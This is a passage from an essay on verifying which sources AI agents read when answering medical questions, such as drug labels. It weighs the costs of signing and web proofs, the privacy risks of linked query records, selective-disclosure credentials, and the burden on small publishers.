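American law gives makers of medical software an indirect reason to show their sources. Certain software that advises health professionals is not regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A clear link to the drug label may help meet this condition, and the maker does not have to prove that the software opened the link. Courts similarly expect lawyers to check the cases they cite, which lawyers can do by reading the cases, regardless of how the AI found them.

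In each of these examples, the law relies on a person to check the source. That works for one label or one case, but less well when an agent reads hundreds of pages.

### Who pays

When a publisher signs its data, most of the cost is for staff and secure equipment, not computing. If the FDA signed its labels, taxpayers would pay for it, while hospitals and AI companies would get much of the benefit.

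Signing each document once, as GPO does, should cost less than signing every response, as Bondar proposes, because a source may send thousands of identical copies of a label that hasn't changed for months.

A publisher might want to sign so that it can prove an agent misquoted it, or so that readers can recognise forged copies. It might refuse because the signature would make its mistakes hard to deny. A publisher that relies on advertising has another reason to refuse, because an agent can read the page without its user seeing an advertisement. Flanagan makes a similar point about shopping agents, which can compare prices and buy without showing the customer any offers. Such a publisher may care more about recognising agents, and perhaps charging them, than about helping them prove what they read.

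Some supporters of attestation argue that it could give publishers something to sell. Text is easy to copy, so publishers struggle to charge an AI company that has already collected it. But the company can't copy a publisher's signed statement that a particular product uses its work under licence. If hospitals, insurers or regulators preferred products with such statements, AI companies would have a reason to pay even for text that anyone can read. Similar statements could cover the experts who tested a model and the pages it retrieved, with links between them.

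The supporters concede that this would make data and expert testing more expensive for AI companies, and that many technical details are unsettled. They also have to assume that buyers will care. A licence is also weak evidence about any single answer, because an AI company could truthfully advertise its agreement with a medical publisher while its agent answered the pharmacist from memory.

Ordinary users have little reason to ask for proof, because an answer with proof looks much like one without it until something goes wrong. A company that pays for proofs has to charge more, or earn less, than a rival whose answers seem just as good. Hospitals and insurers are more likely to ask, because they may have to pay when a wrong answer harms someone, and they buy enough to put the requirement in a contract.

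What they would pay depends very much on the check. Suppose a hospital group's agent answers 10,000 questions a day and fetches a 64 KB label for each:

- *Saving the pages.* Six months of labels take up about 117 GB, which costs a few dollars a month to store.
- *Making web proofs.* At 30 MB per proof, TLSNotary's split-key method would send about 300 GB to the notary every day, more than 450 times the size of the labels themselves. Labels of this length would probably need more.
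- *Checking by hand.* If a pharmacist took three minutes to compare an answer with its label, checking every answer would take 500 working hours a day.

The group could almost certainly check only a sample by hand. Cheaper signatures would not change that, because the main expense is judging whether the label supports the answer.

### What the records reveal

Six months of saved questions would be very useful to an auditor, but also to anyone who wanted information about the patients. Flanagan objects to identifying agents because their records can reveal what people were trying to do as well as what they did. A list of the airline websites somebody visited reveals fairly little about them, but their instruction to an agent might show that they have a medical condition, a tight budget and a job interview their employer doesn't know about.

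Linked records make this worse. A pharmacist, a student or a patient might ask a single question about oxycodone and gabapentin. But if the same person's agent also asks about opioid withdrawal, sick leave and nearby clinics within a week, anyone who can connect the questions can guess that the person is dependent on opioids.

Several of the proposed checks would create such connections. Under Bondar's scheme, the source receives the agent's identifier with every question. A public log of receipts would make the record available to more people, and replacing each question with its hash may not hide the question. For example, 2,000 drugs form about two million pairs. If the agent uses a standard wording, an ordinary computer can hash the question for every pair in seconds and look for a match. The agent's software can prevent this by adding a long, secret random value to each question before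 hashing it.

*Selective disclosure* lets people prove one fact from a credential without showing the others. An IETF group called SPICE, which Flanagan co-chairs, includes it in its work on digital credentials, according to Flanagan's *SPICE* (2026). In a common design, a hospital could use it like this:

1. The hospital lists facts about the pharmacist, such as name, licence number and role.
2. It adds a different random value to each fact and computes a hash, *h* = H(random value, label, fact).
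3. It signs the list of hashes, then gives the pharmacist's software the list, the facts and the random values.
4. When a service asks for the pharmacist's role, the software sends the signed list, the role and that fact's random value.
5. The service computes the hash, finds it in the list and checks the hospital's signature. It learns neither the name nor the licence number.

The signed list looks the same every time, so two services that compare their records can still tell that they dealt with the same person. The hospital can prevent this by issuing many single-use credentials, or by using newer signatures that look different each time. But the service still sees the question, the time and usually the network address. In a small town with one hospital, "a pharmacist at this hospital" may identify someone nearly as well as a name.

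Another protection is to give the agent a separate identifier for every service. A label database and a clinic's booking site then couldn't match their records by identifier, but they might match them by time or network address. The company that runs the agent could still see everything, and so could whoever issued the identifiers if they kept a list.

Some services may not need to identify anyone. Flanagan notes that a service can establish an agent's authority to act without necessarily learning who granted it. Public drug labels require even less checking, because anyone may read them. DailyMed offers its labels for bulk download, so a hospital could keep a complete copy and let its agent search it. DailyMed would never receive the question, and if it signed each label once, the hospital could still prove where the text came from. The hospital would have to update its copy often.

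An auditor can investigate wrong answers only if somebody keeps records connecting each question, page and reply, so this kind of auditing rules out full privacy. The hospital could keep the records itself and publish only a hash of each day's records, made with a secret random value. Outsiders would learn nothing from the hash, and the hospital couldn't later change the records without an auditor noticing. But it could still refuse to hand them over or claim to have lost them.

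### Small publishers and private agents

The fixed costs of signing are hardest on small publishers. Suppose keys, staff and an audit cost $10,000 a year. A national database that answers ten million queries a year would pay a tenth of a cent for each, while a specialist poison centre that answers 2,000 would pay $5. If the centre decided not to sign, and hospitals' contracts allowed only signed sources, agents would stop reading it even when it had the best advice. Agents could also miss corrections to official texts, such as a study that contradicts a drug label, if they appeared in a small journal that doesn't sign.

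Website certificates once posed a similar problem. In 2015, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began issuing them for free and provided software to automate the checks. Hosting companies could likewise sign pages for all their customers at little extra cost. The signatures would show that a small publisher's pages are authentic, but not that the publisher is an authority on the subject.

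Strict rules could also exclude small users. Loosemore's checklist for services includes the rule "No signature, no entry." A patient who runs a home-made agent may have no recognised operator to sign for it. The patient could let the agent use an ordinary browser session instead, so the rule might lead people to hide their agents.

Web proofs and hardware relays suit small publishers better because they require no work from the publisher. Buyers can also help by having agents mark unsigned pages as unverified instead of discarding them. The pharmacist could then read the poison centre's advice, see that it was unsigned, and phone the centre.
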